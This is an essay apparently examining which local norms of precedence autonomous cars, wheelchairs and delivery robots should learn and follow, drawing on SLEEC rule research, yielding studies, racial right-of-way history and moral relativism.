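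The company says its cars have had 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the places where it operates. That figure did not cover London. In tens of thousands of miles there, the cars would meet a great many pedestrians, but that distance is far too short to measure serious crashes, since British drivers cover millions of miles for each serious injury. The 92% figure also does not measure whether a car gives way politely or leaves people standing at the kerb.

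Waymo said in January 2026 that it aimed to open a fully driverless service in London by the fourth quarter of the year, according to The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year* adds that approval depends on the Automated Vehicles Act, and that cars must pass tests to prove they are at least as safe, competent and careful as human drivers. That standard covers some local norms indirectly, because a careful driver in London expects people to cross between parked cars, but it does not specify what a car should do when it meets another driver in a street wide enough for one.

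Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying passengers first. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving vehicles* (2026) reports that they launched the service at the beginning of September 2026, with a driver ready to take over. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally require a human driver. Britain had opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May, but this service did not use it. The launch showed that people in London could book a car that drove itself under supervision, but not that the car could manage without the driver.

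The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often safety drivers have to take over at zebra crossings and when people cross mid-street. If a car met 300 people waiting at zebra crossings and the safety driver never had to take over, the true takeover rate would probably be below 1%. Observers on the pavement could also count how often the car stopped, since a safety driver may not take over when it rudely but safely drives past someone.

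In Tokyo, Waymo began in 2025 by having drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu drive its cars by hand. These drivers can show Waymo where taxis usually stop and how cyclists use narrow streets. They may also pass on habits that it should not copy, such as failing to stop for pedestrians at crossings without signals. Waymo would have to use recordings of their driving to predict what other drivers will do, and take its own car's duty to stop from the traffic code.

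## Context in assistive robots

Assistive robots help people with disabilities, illnesses or the limits of old age. A passenger whose robotaxi is too cautious at a junction can usually get out and walk, but a person in a robotic wheelchair may not be able to, and a collision that would barely hurt a healthy pedestrian could injure them badly. The wheelchair therefore has to protect its user and still get them through a doorway, while taking bystanders' interests into account.

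Many assistive robots work in hospitals and care homes, where people's roles can matter more than their ages. A robot that went only by age could let the wrong person through first, even in a town where custom strongly favors letting older people go first.

### Whose turn the robot takes

A robotic wheelchair has the same standing as its user, including any priority that comes with age. A delivery robot has no passenger, but its errand can still justify giving it priority. For example, people should let a robot through if it is carrying blood to an operating theatre, for the patient's sake.

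Priority belongs to the user of an assistive robot, who should be able to give it up or refuse it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) describes public-desk software that follows such choices. Ana has number 3, Bob has number 4, and Luc, who is blind, has number 5. When number 3 comes up, the software calls Luc if Ana has agreed to give way to blind people and Luc has asked for priority. If Luc hasn't asked, it calls Ana. A wheelchair could store a similar preference for a user who dislikes strangers waving them ahead.

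When two people in a numbered queue swap numbers, nobody else waits longer. People at a doorway have no numbers, so when one person lets a wheelchair through, everyone behind that person also waits longer, even though they haven't agreed to it.

It may seem safest for the chair to let everybody else go first, but its user could wait a very long time. Suppose the chair needs a gap of 6 seconds to get through a door, and people arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. Its average wait in seconds is then

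(e^(6λ) − 1 − 6λ)/λ

If somebody arrives every 3 seconds on average, the wheelchair waits about 13 seconds, but if somebody arrives every second, it waits more than six and a half minutes. In practice someone would probably stop for the chair sooner, but its user would depend on a stranger giving way at every busy door. If the chair let three people pass and then signalled that it was about to go, the user would wait much less and the people behind them would be delayed by about 6 seconds.

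### How places bring norms to mind

Malle and colleagues use the term "norm competence" for a robot's ability to represent a community's norms, recognize which of them apply and act on them. After surveying people about libraries, beaches and other places, they tested how readily people recognize a setting's norms.

Researchers showed 100 people pictures of four places, each paired with 14 actions. Half of the actions were among the most common answers for that place in an earlier survey, and half came from other places. Participants pressed a key to say whether people should do each action there or, in another version, whether they should not.

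Participants recognized 92% to 93% of the local prescriptions and accepted about half of those from other places. For prohibitions, the rates were 70% to 82% whether or not the norm was local, perhaps because many prohibitions apply almost everywhere. People recognized local prescriptions fastest, in about 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 seconds for everything else.

Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptive norms of any place it enters, because people will think of them immediately and expect the robot to follow them. That seems reasonable for a hospital ward, although the experiment measured only how people judge pictures.

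A robot may also need to behave differently in the same place at different times. Malle and colleagues give the example of a nursing robot that should be quiet in a patient's room, but answer the patient's questions and announce itself when it brings medication. They treat these as separate contexts, each with its own norms. The robot would also have to tell whether the patient is alone or with a doctor or a visitor.

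To settle conflicts between norms, they propose giving each one a force between −1, for the strongest prohibition, and +1, for the strongest prescription. The robot then looks for the action that violates its norms least. For example, suppose efficiency has a force of 0.3 and letting an older person pass has a force of 0.5. Waiting at the doorway violates only the weaker norm, so the chair should wait. If its user is in pain and sparing them pain has a force of 0.4, waiting violates two norms. Neither alone outweighs letting the older person pass, but their combined force of 0.7 does, so the chair should go first.

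People would correct the robot's norms in a game, first in text and later in virtual reality. The robot could misjudge the context, miss a norm, or give a norm the wrong force. A user who only said "That was rude" would not tell the robot which of these mistakes to correct. As of 2020, Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the complete system.

### Rules with exceptions

Another approach is to write down when one norm gives way to another. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, developed a method for writing SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. It has five stages:

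1. Choose the principles that matter, such as privacy and avoiding harm.
2. Match them to what the robot can sense and do, and draft simple rules.
3. Look for ways in which each rule could cause harm or offence.
4. Identify conflicts between principles, and decide which matters more in that setting.
5. Add defeaters to the rule, then check the new version for further problems.

One example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. In the first draft of one rule, the robot must open the curtains whenever the user asks. This respects the user's wishes, but people outside might see the user undressed. A defeater (an exception that overrides the rule) therefore requires the robot to keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed and explain why. The refusal could upset the user, so a second defeater requires the robot to open the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

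Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and members of the public to help write the rules. Each group may notice different problems. For example, under one of their rules the robot must close the curtains when it dresses someone, unless the room is on the third floor or above. A resident whose window faces a taller building would probably object to that exception.

### Encoding the doorway

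The same method can produce a rule for the doorway. Suppose the wheelchair's user is 50 and local people let their elders go first. The engineers might write the rule in this order:

1. When an older person reaches the door at the same time as the chair, wait.
2. Unless there is an emergency, in which case back away and keep the doorway clear.
3. Unless the user is in pain, in which case ask to go first.
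4. Unless people are queuing, in which case keep the user's place in the queue.
5. Unless the older person waves the chair through, in which case go.

When several exceptions apply, the later ones override the earlier ones. If an old man waved the chair through while a nurse was running to an emergency, the chair would follow the wave and move into her path. The engineers should therefore reverse the order of the exceptions to wave, queue, pain, emergency.

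Researchers also interpret a series of "unless" clauses in two different ways. When Troquard and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into logic, they treat each exception as an exception to the one before it, so it applies only if all the earlier ones also hold. In the language that Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, any exception can apply without the others, and the last one that holds decides what the robot does. With an older person at the door and the exceptions in the corrected order, the two readings give these results:

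| What else is true | Each exception needs the earlier ones | The last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wait | Wait |
| Wave | Go | Go |
| Queue | Wait | Keep place in queue |
| Pain | Wait | Ask to go first |
| Emergency | Wait | Keep doorway clear |
| Wave and emergency | Go | Keep doorway clear |
| All four | Keep doorway clear | Keep doorway clear |

The four exceptions can combine in 16 ways, and the two readings give the same result in only five. Eight combinations include an emergency, and under the first reading the chair would ignore it in seven. The second reading is clearly the better choice for this rule. Engineers would not have noticed the difference from the curtain example, because the robot opens the curtains under both the default and the last exception, so the two readings always give the same result.

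The first reading also creates a gap in a rule for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes exercise at a rehabilitation centre. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for this robot, some of which apply only at certain times, such as during meals or training. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, with three exceptions:

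- if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them;
- if it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like to do;
- if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately made the third exception depend on the others, so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who only lacked motivation. They leave severe problems to other software. But a patient who finished every repetition and hurt a knee would not meet the first condition, so under this rule the robot would show the next exercise a minute later.

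### How 64 situations arise

The doorway rule depends on six yes-or-no features: whether someone reaches the door at the same time as the chair, whether that person is older than the user, and whether each of the four exceptions holds. These features give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, although some are impossible, such as a person waving when nobody is there.

The rule applies only when the first two features are true, so it covers 16 of the 64 combinations. Half of the other 48 include an emergency. If the nurse running towards the door is younger than the user and nobody else is there, the emergency exception does not apply, because it is part of a rule about older people. Emergencies therefore need a separate rule that applies whoever is at the door.

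Each added feature doubles the number of combinations. A computer can list them easily, but people have to decide what the robot should do in each one. If each decision took a minute, 64 would take about an hour, and the million or so combinations of 20 features would take about two years without a break. General rules save most of this work because each one covers many combinations, but that also makes it easier to overlook the combinations where a rule is wrong. Reasoning about large sets of rules can be slow even for a computer. Troquard and colleagues prove that no known method can quickly work out a robot's obligations from every set of SLEEC rules.

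### Finding conflicts

Separate rules can demand incompatible actions. Calinescu and colleagues show how software can find such conflicts, using a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergency support:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call for support within 2 minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call for support within 4 minutes, unless they do not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

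Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute, and the second forbids one until the fourth. A program called a model checker can find this conflict by working through possible sequences of events and the time between them.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute. This removes the conflict, because the ban would always end before the deadline for responding to the alarm. But it would also weaken the user's right to refuse help when there is no fire, since the robot could call after a minute. Lifting the ban when the alarm sounds would be better. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the smoke alarm overriding the user's refusal in this way while the robot is running.

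A second checking method showed that the robot would never be allowed to call for help for an unconscious person, who can't agree to the call. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limited the ban on calling without agreement to people who can respond. The robot then needs to find out whether someone can respond, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Conflicts between a wheelchair's user and a bystander can have the same structure. Suppose one rule requires the chair to move within 2 seconds when its user says "go", and another requires it to stand still for 4 seconds when an older person reaches the door. A model checker would find that the chair can't obey both rules if both happen at once. Cutting the 4 seconds to 1 would remove the conflict, but an older person with a walking stick might need more than a second to start walking.

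The software can't decide whether the user or the old man should wait, and the people who do decide may hear only the user's side. The user and their family are likely to help set up the chair, while the old man may not know about it until it blocks his way. The engineers could reduce this bias by asking other residents and visitors about the same doorway, and by asking users what they would want if they met somebody else's chair.

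Engineers also need to check that the robot, as designed, can follow the rules. In another example from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls, and it takes so long to abandon the task that it calls for help after 5 minutes instead of 4. The rule is fine in this case, so the engineers have to change how the robot switches between tasks.

### What formal checking cannot settle

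Checking can show that the rule "If the user is in pain, ask to go first" is consistent with the other rules, but not how much discomfort counts as pain. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The chair could then treat "the user is in pain" as true to a degree of 0.7. It would still have to ask or stay silent, so somebody would have to decide whether 0.7 was enough. A user who seldom complains might need a lower threshold than one who winces at every bump.

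Even a clear rule can fail if the robot misjudges the situation. Suppose the user is in pain during 2% of encounters at doors, and the software detects this 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other encounters. In 1,000 encounters, it would correctly report pain 18 times and wrongly report it 49 times. Nearly three quarters of the requests the chair made because of pain would be mistaken, and people who met it every day might stop taking them seriously. A button that lets the user signal pain would be a more reliable trigger for this exception.

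No list of exceptions is complete. The old man might stop in the doorway to read a notice, and the rule would keep the chair waiting behind him until he moved. An engineer could add an exception for reading notices, but the man might also be looking for his glasses or talking to a friend. Townsend and colleagues accept that rule-writers can't foresee everything, and suggest that they stop revising when another round would add nothing useful. The chair also needs a fallback for when its rules don't help, such as asking its user.

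De Sanctis and colleagues make it easier to correct a rule after the robot has started work. Their software keeps the rules separate from the robot's other programming, so engineers can add or remove a rule without rebuilding the rest. They report that checking the rules caused negligible delay in simulation and on a real robot. But someone still has to notice that a rule is wrong, and a bystander annoyed by the robot may not know who to tell.

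### Culture as a first guess

An assistive robot often spends weeks or years with the same person, so it can learn far more about them than a robotaxi can about a pedestrian. CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that ran from 2017 to 2020, developed software for Pepper, a talking humanoid robot. The software started with assumptions about what people from the user's cultural background were likely to prefer, and revised them as it talked to the user.

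A single answer from a user can sharply change a robot's guess based on the user's culture. Suppose 70% of people from a user's background like a robot to bow when it greets them, and users' answers about this are right 95% of the time. If the robot asks and the user says no, the probability that the user likes bowing falls from 70% to about 11%. With no information about culture, the robot would have started at 50%, and the same answer would have lowered the probability to 5%. Cultural background therefore matters most before the first conversation and for questions the robot never asks.

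The project tested the robot in a randomized trial in care homes in England and Japan (Papadopoulos et al., 2021). One group of residents used Pepper with the full cultural software, another used it with a more limited version, and the third received usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the robot for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Questionnaires measured residents' quality of life and loneliness.

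Thirty-three residents completed the trial. Emotional wellbeing improved significantly more with the full version than with usual care. The two robot groups combined also improved significantly more than the usual-care group, so the benefit may have come from having a robot to talk to, whether or not it adapted to the resident's culture. Changes in loneliness were not significant. The trial was small and short, and it tested conversation and companionship, so it can't show whether the same approach would work for a wheelchair at a doorway.

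Cultural assumptions about people may not apply to robots. In a 2014 online survey, Michiel Joosse and his colleagues asked 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina how a robot should approach a group. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans, while Argentinians answered much like the Americans. Yet in Sorokowska and colleagues' survey, Argentinians let human strangers come closer than people in any other country surveyed. The two surveys asked different questions, but an engineer should be wary of using data about people to set a robot's distance.

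### Where a robot waits

A robot can show whether it will yield by where it waits and how it moves. NAVER LABS Europe studied this with a robot waiting for a lift. In one experiment, a hidden operator controlled the robot, and participants liked it to wait in a fixed position because they could see it and predict its behaviour. They also wanted it to adapt when the situation changed.

The researchers then trained a model to choose acceptable places to wait and tried it on a real robot. People could often tell from the robot's position and movement whether it would let them go first. When the robot claimed priority, its position was not always enough, and people expected a clearer signal to justify its going ahead of them.

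Some people also mistook the robot's slight turns and safety pauses for giving way, and took back their turn. A wheelchair could cause the same confusion at a doorway. If it stopped for half a second to check a sensor, the old man might step forward just as it started again. The chair would be safer if it treated any pause as a new encounter and checked what he was doing before it moved.

NAVER's researchers also designed two explicit signals. To yield, the robot moved slowly backwards and pulsed blue lights. To claim priority, it moved slowly forwards with an alert sound and a blue light pointing ahead. Most participants understood both. They considered the backward movement polite, but found the forward movement more aggressive and thought only an urgent errand would justify it. NAVER gives no sample sizes for these studies, so it is hard to tell how many people misunderstood the signals.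 People who can't see or hear well might need different signals.

In their University of Oslo master's thesis, *Hey, I'm walking here!*, Søyland and Søyseth (2017) had older people meet and pass a mobile robot. The participants lived in their own flats in a building with shared areas. The researchers made the robot yield or stop in some encounters and let it steer itself in others. They also held interviews and a focus group, and watched automated transport vehicles at an Oslo hospital.

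Søyland and Søyseth found that robots and older people can get in each other's way, and described a standstill with one of the hospital vehicles. They recommend finding likely trouble spots before a robot arrives and planning routes that avoid conflicts, even if those routes are less efficient. A delivery robot could take a longer corridor to avoid a narrow doorway outside a dining room at lunchtime. The study was exploratory, so it is better for identifying problems than for estimating how often they occur.

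A robot that can't avoid a conflict may have to ask somebody to move. NAVER tested a delivery robot that began with soft beeps and lights, then moved to make its intention clearer, and finally displayed a polite request on its screen. Sound and text together worked best, and people were more willing to step aside than to move an object in the way. The tests took place in an airport-like setting. In a care home, the person in the way may be leaning on a walking frame, and stepping aside could take several seconds and risk a fall. A delivery robot there should usually back up and wait, but a wheelchair may first have to ask its user whether they can do that.

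## Which local norms a machine should follow

Engineers who have taught a machine a local norm still have to decide whether it should follow that norm. The simplest policy is to do whatever local people do, and the argument for it runs as follows:

1. People rely on local norms to predict one another.
2. A machine that departs from those norms is harder to predict, so it causes more collisions and standstills.
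3. A machine from elsewhere is like a guest, and a guest should not impose foreign manners.
4. A machine should therefore do as local people do.

### Prediction and hospitality

People use norms to predict what others will do, but a norm helps with this only where most people follow it. In 2021, pedestrians could count on the next car to stop in Nagano and to keep going in Okayama.

A machine can also be predictable without copying human behaviour. People know what a tram will do because all trams behave the same way, even though they don't move like cars or pedestrians. If every delivery robot in the world waited at doorways, people would soon learn to go ahead of it. Uniform behaviour would work less well for choosing which side to pass on. If robots kept right everywhere, people in Tokyo, who tend to keep left, would have to break that habit for each robot and return to it for the next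 person.

A machine needs to learn some norms that it shouldn't follow. A robotaxi in Pittsburgh can avoid making the Pittsburgh left and still predict that the driver opposite will make one. The need to predict what people will do is therefore a strong reason for a machine to learn local norms, but a weaker reason to follow them.

The comparison with a guest has other problems. A guest usually comes alone, by invitation, and then goes home, whereas a robotaxi company may run thousands of vehicles in a city for years, and few of the pedestrians they meet invited them. The company can do more harm than a guest by ignoring local manners, so it has more reason to respect them. But guests don't have to join in when their hosts mistreat somebody, and some norms about who goes first have been a form of mistreatment.

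### The racial right of way

In the segregated American South, and in parts of the North, custom required Black pedestrians to make way for white ones. *Walking While Black* (Roberts, Tolliver-Chavez and Isom, 2026) describes how Black people had to step off the pavement or walk on the side nearest the street, leaving white people the safer side next to the buildings. The custom was called "giving whites the wall", and anyone who refused risked abuse, assault, arrest or lynching. In Little Rock, Arkansas, in the late 1950s, two white boys ordered Johnny Gray and his sister off the pavement on their way to school, and Gray punched a white student in the scuffle.

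The custom spread to the roads. An excerpt from the historian Mia Bay's *Traveling Black*, on the history website Bunk, describes a "racial right-of-way" that required Black drivers to let white drivers go first at junctions, even when the Black driver had arrived earlier. This lasted through the 1950s in some counties. Custom in Mississippi also forbade Black drivers to overtake white drivers on unpaved roads.

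In the doorway game, "white people first" is as stable as any other tie-break, but the white person scores 2 and the Black person 1 every time they meet. Bay doubts that the rule even organized traffic well. She told Penn Today that a Black driver who waited at a stop sign for every white driver to pass would have annoyed the white driver behind. But smoother traffic would not have made the custom acceptable. The historian Ronald Davis wrote for the Jim Crow Museum that the whole purpose of the etiquette was to make Black people demonstrate their inferiority.

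*Jim Crow Guide*, by the activist Stetson Kennedy (1959), explained to visitors the racial etiquette they would find in the South. In a passage that Bay quotes, Kennedy advised that a nonwhite motorist could safely claim right of way only over another nonwhite motorist. A visitor who complied under threat did nothing wrong. A delivery robot would have faced no such threat, and if it had waited for white pedestrians and driven on past Black ones, it would have helped to enforce the custom. The rule about guests therefore needs an exception for norms that demean people.

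An occupied wheelchair is a harder case, because its user would have been punished for a breach. A Black user could have been killed if the manufacturer had, on principle, programmed the chair not to leave the pavement. The user, not the manufacturer, should have made that decision.

### Drivers who yield less to Black pedestrians

Experiments suggest that some American drivers still yield less readily to Black pedestrians. Few people would defend this pattern as a rule, but a machine that learned from drivers could copy it.

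In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) sent three Black and three white men in identical clothes to a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. Each man stood at the kerb, turned slightly towards the traffic and waited for a driver to yield. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the crossing, so the experiment measured courtesy. In *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with men and women at another Portland crossing, before and after the city added stripes, signs and a stop line.

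| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| **Goddard and colleagues** | | |
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Average number of cars that drove past | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Two or more cars drove past | 22.2% | 45.2% |
| Average wait | 7.4 s | 9.8 s |
| **Kahn and colleagues, after the markings** | | |
| First car stopped | 59% | 49% |
| Average wait | about 8.3 s | about 8.5 s |
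| Car stopped beyond the stop line | 46% | 70% |

In the earlier experiment, the differences in waiting time and in the number of passing cars are statistically significant if each of the 88 crossings counts as independent evidence. But only six men made those crossings. Even if every Black man had waited longer on average than every white man, chance alone would separate the two groups completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

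Waiting times hardly differed in the later experiment, and only one Black woman took part after the city marked the crossing. The clearest difference was that drivers stopped closer to Black pedestrians. Before the markings, a car stopped in only 60 of 319 trials, and Kahn and colleagues found no clear difference by race. When hardly any drivers stop, they have little opportunity to discriminate between pedestrians.

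Results from Las Vegas are mixed. In *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), Coughenour and colleagues found that at a crossing in a high-income area, more cars drove past a Black woman than past a white woman once she was in the road. At the kerb, however, the white woman did worse there than at a crossing in a low-income area. The experiment used only one woman of each race, so it could not separate the effect of race from that of other differences between them. MinnPost's *People who drive expensive cars are less likely to yield to pedestrians* (2020) reports a further analysis in which drivers stopped 31% of the time for white volunteers and 24–25% of the time for Black ones. According to UNLV, where the researchers worked, that analysis used video from an earlier UNLV study, so it may not be independent evidence. Together, the experiments make a racial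 difference likely but leave its size uncertain.

Pedestrians may also treat each other differently by race. The Journalist's Resource describes a study by Bryce Dietrich and Melissa Sands, who used traffic cameras to track 3,552 people walking past two men talking on a New York pavement. People left 3.1 to 4.4 inches (8 to 11 cm) more room around a pair of Black men than around a pair of white men. A robot trained on such recordings to judge personal space could learn to keep farther away from Black people, and its engineers might not notice, because extra distance usually looks polite.

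Software trained on data without race labels could still learn racial bias, because camera images show skin colour. Bias can also enter through accurate predictions. If Black pedestrians have learned that cars tend to keep going, they may wait longer at the kerb, and a car that predicts this may drive on. A fixed rule to stop for anybody waiting at a marked crossing would be safer. Engineers could test the software by altering only the pedestrian's skin colour in a recording and checking that the car still stops in the same place.

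Height raises a similar issue. Stulp and colleagues concluded that taller people tend to go first through a narrow passage, but hardly anyone would tell a robot to make shorter people wait.

### Whether age is different

Age precedence also ranks people by something they cannot change. But most people hold both the lower and the higher rank over a lifetime, which is not true of ranking by race. The philosopher Norman Daniels used this point in the 1980s to argue that dividing health care by age need not be unfair in the way that dividing it by race would be.

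Suppose the people in a town are spread evenly between the ages of 0 and 80, and the older person always goes first. Over a lifetime, someone who lives to 80 goes first in half of their meetings and averages 1.5 points in the doorway game, while someone who dies at 40 goes first in only a quarter and averages 1.25. Under the racial rule, a Black person would score 1 in every meeting with a white person throughout their life.

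Age precedence is therefore fairest where people live about equally long and the rule stays the same. A woman who defers to her elders for 40 years and then moves to a town where the young go first has to give way both when she is young and when she is old. This matters little if she waits only a second or two at a door, but it would matter much more if age determined who received medical treatment.

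Age can also influence yielding for reasons unrelated to respect. Goddard and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which drivers were more likely to yield to pedestrians in their own age group. Many drivers are of working age, so a robotaxi that copied them could favour working-age pedestrians over children and old people.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded in 2017 that software must not distinguish between potential victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A 2021 amendment to the country's Road Traffic Act includes a similar ban. Neither covers ordinary courtesies such as letting an old woman cross first, because these don't involve sacrificing one person for another.

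German traffic regulations require extra care around children and older people. A robotaxi in Germany should consider age when deciding how carefully to approach a crossing, but ignore it if it ever has to choose between victims. Both duties could apply if the car braked so sharply for an old man that a cyclist ran into the back of it, and courtesy to the man would not justify endangering the cyclist.

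### What differences between customs prove

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a culture or some other framework. Differences between customs do not prove it. People in different countries have disagreed about the causes of disease too, and some of them were wrong. Customs can also differ without conflicting. Japanese drivers keep left and German drivers keep right, but both follow the rule of keeping to the side that everyone else uses.

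Different customs can also express the same value. The philosopher James Rachels illustrated this with a story from the Greek historian Herodotus about Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and Callatians, who ate theirs. Each group was horrified by the other's custom, but both were honouring the dead. Respect for the old could vary in the same way. Young people in one town might let an old man through a door first, while those in another might go ahead of him to hold it open and check that the floor beyond was not slippery. A camera would record opposite orders of precedence, even though both customs express respect.

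A relativist can reply that the shared value is too vague to settle anything. Two towns may both respect the old and still disagree about whether an old man should go ahead of a pregnant woman, or how long a queue of younger people should wait for him. J. L. Mackie, who doubted that objective values exist, argued in 1977 that people often don't derive their judgements from general principles. Someone appalled when a teenager pushes past an old man, for example, reacts to the act itself.

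The reply is a good reason not to assume that there is a hidden agreement behind every difference. It does not establish relativism, because people who share a value can still be wrong about how much weight it should have relative to other values.

Relativism would not support a policy of conformity. The principle that everyone should follow local norms is meant to apply everywhere, and Bernard Williams criticized relativists in 1972 for combining such a universal principle with the claim that morality is relative to each society. A relativist also has to say whose norms count as local. Black and white southerners lived in the same towns, but many Black southerners rejected the etiquette that white people imposed on them.

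### A machine that always gives way

A designer could try to avoid these questions by making a machine give way to everybody, everywhere. The machine would not have to estimate anyone's age or learn a local order of precedence. It could not use its weight to claim space, and it would treat Black and white pedestrians alike. Delivering a parcel five seconds later does no harm, and nobody is humiliated when a delivery robot stands aside. In the doorway game, a chair that always waited also did much better than one with the wrong rule.

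Some laws already require pavement robots to yield to pedestrians. Florida gives delivery robots most of the rights and duties of a pedestrian but requires them to yield to actual pedestrians. Since 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has required small, remotely operated delivery vehicles to give way to people on foot. But Japanese law counts wheelchair users as pedestrians, so an autonomous wheelchair that always gave way would deprive its user of a pedestrian's rights.

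Stopping does not always help other people, either. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two kinds of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halted directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. All four stopped, waited a few seconds and began to walk round it, but then the robot set off again, and the mother had to pull her child along to get past. In another, a robot was cleaning an empty area by a gate when a plane's passengers came through, and it got stuck among them until a supervisor drove it away. The clips show that people can't tell whether a motionless robot is giving way, but not how often such things happen, because the researchers chose clips that illustrated problems.

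In dense crowds, a cautious robot may stop. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. Suppose two people, each 50 cm wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. If the robot's planner assumes that each person could drift up to 25 cm per second to either side, after two seconds each could be anywhere in a strip 1.5 metres wide. Together the two strips can fill the corridor, so the planner may find no safe path.

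Trautman and Krause argued that a dense crowd may have no free path until people make room for each other, so better predictions of each person would not be enough. To find a way through, a planner has to expect this cooperation. A robot that must never cause anyone to move aside cannot rely on it.

London's taxi trade has a similar complaint about cars. Japan Today carried a 2026 report in which Steve McNamara, head of London's taxi association, said autonomous vehicles tend to wait until the road is completely clear, and that in parts of London this could take until Christmas. His members compete with robotaxis, and he gave no measurements. The arithmetic is on his side, however, if a car really does wait for a very large gap. Suppose cars pass a side road at random, one every 3 seconds on average. Using the same formula as for the wheelchair at a busy door, the average wait is:

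| Gap the car insists on | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 39 minutes |

A human driver would probably edge forward, as a request for cooperation, until somebody let them in. An autonomous car that never makes such a request will delay its passengers and everyone behind it.

People want small vehicles to be cautious in crowds. For *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2021), Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping centre or airport. About half imagined walking near the cart and the rest riding in it. Both groups preferred the cart to follow people going its way rather than open a path through an oncoming crowd. They thought slowing down or stopping was safer than swerving when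 someone crossed in front of it. They also thought coming to a full stop for a child was safer and more intelligent than steering round them.

But staying behind people can also cause a problem. In one question, the cart came up behind a pedestrian who had other people on one side and traffic cones on the other. Most participants who imagined being that pedestrian said they would move out of the way, often because having the cart behind them made them uneasy. Those who imagined being passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay where it was. A cart that follows someone closely may therefore put pressure on them even though it is giving way, so it would do better to drop back.

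Golchoubian and colleagues warn that imagining a sketched scene differs from meeting a real cart, and that their results may apply only to the United States, Canada and other countries that drive on the right. Participants thought the cart was safer if it signalled before taking priority, so they did not rule out letting it go first. Giving way is a sensible default for a delivery robot if it moves clear of people's paths and can eventually signal to go first. A wheelchair should signal sooner, because its user loses time whenever it waits.

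### Who speaks for a place

Engineers could learn a place's norms from what most people do, what they say in surveys, what local government decides or what individual users choose, but these sources can conflict.

Counts of behaviour give more weight to people who walk more. Suppose 10,000 residents of a town each make two trips a day through its centre, and 15,000 tourists each make four. If 80% of residents keep left and 80% of tourists keep right, a camera will record 65% of walkers on the right, while a survey of residents will show that most keep left. A robot should keep right when passing people there, because it will mostly meet tourists. But a count is a poor guide to who should go first, because it includes people who give way out of fear. In Mississippi in 1950, a camera would have recorded Black pedestrians stepping into the street, but not the threat that made them do it.

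Researchers can survey people about whether they approve of a norm, and compare the answers of those who go first with the answers of those who wait. The result depends on who is surveyed. A survey of Southern voters in 1950 would have missed most Black adults, because the states kept them from voting. Local governments have the authority to make rules, as Nagoya's did for escalators, and Florida lets counties and cities regulate the safe operation of delivery robots. But Southern governments backed segregation. A machine guided by counts, voter surveys or local officials would have followed the racial right of way, so machines also need limits that no local majority can remove, such as a ban on ranking people by race.

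Letting users choose their own settings protects people who dislike the local norm, such as wheelchair users who don't want priority. But users should not be able to choose a setting such as "never wait for teenagers", because it takes turns from other people. Giving way can also be discriminatory, if a user sets the wheelchair to do so only for people of a particular ethnic group.

Norms also change, sometimes because people refuse to follow them. UNC Libraries quotes the historian Leon Litwack on a white North Carolinian who complained in the early twentieth century that Black people were keeping to the inner side of the pavement. Lasch-Quinn (1999) writes in *How to Behave Sensitively* that the civil rights movement sought to abolish racial protocol in everyday encounters as well as to win equal rights. A machine that had learned the older manners would have treated pedestrians differently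 by race, as the complainant wanted.

A large fleet could delay such changes even for a harmless convention. Suppose robots make up 10% of the traffic in a town's corridors and all keep left, because most people once did. If 53% of people now keep right, about 52% of the traffic a walker meets will still keep left, so a newcomer does best to keep left too. If robots make up a share f of the traffic, most traffic keeps to the old side until more than 0.5/(1 − f) of people have switched. This threshold is about 56% when f is 10% and 62.5% when it is 20%. Engineers could reduce this delay by regularly measuring how people behave when no robots are near and updating the fleet to match.

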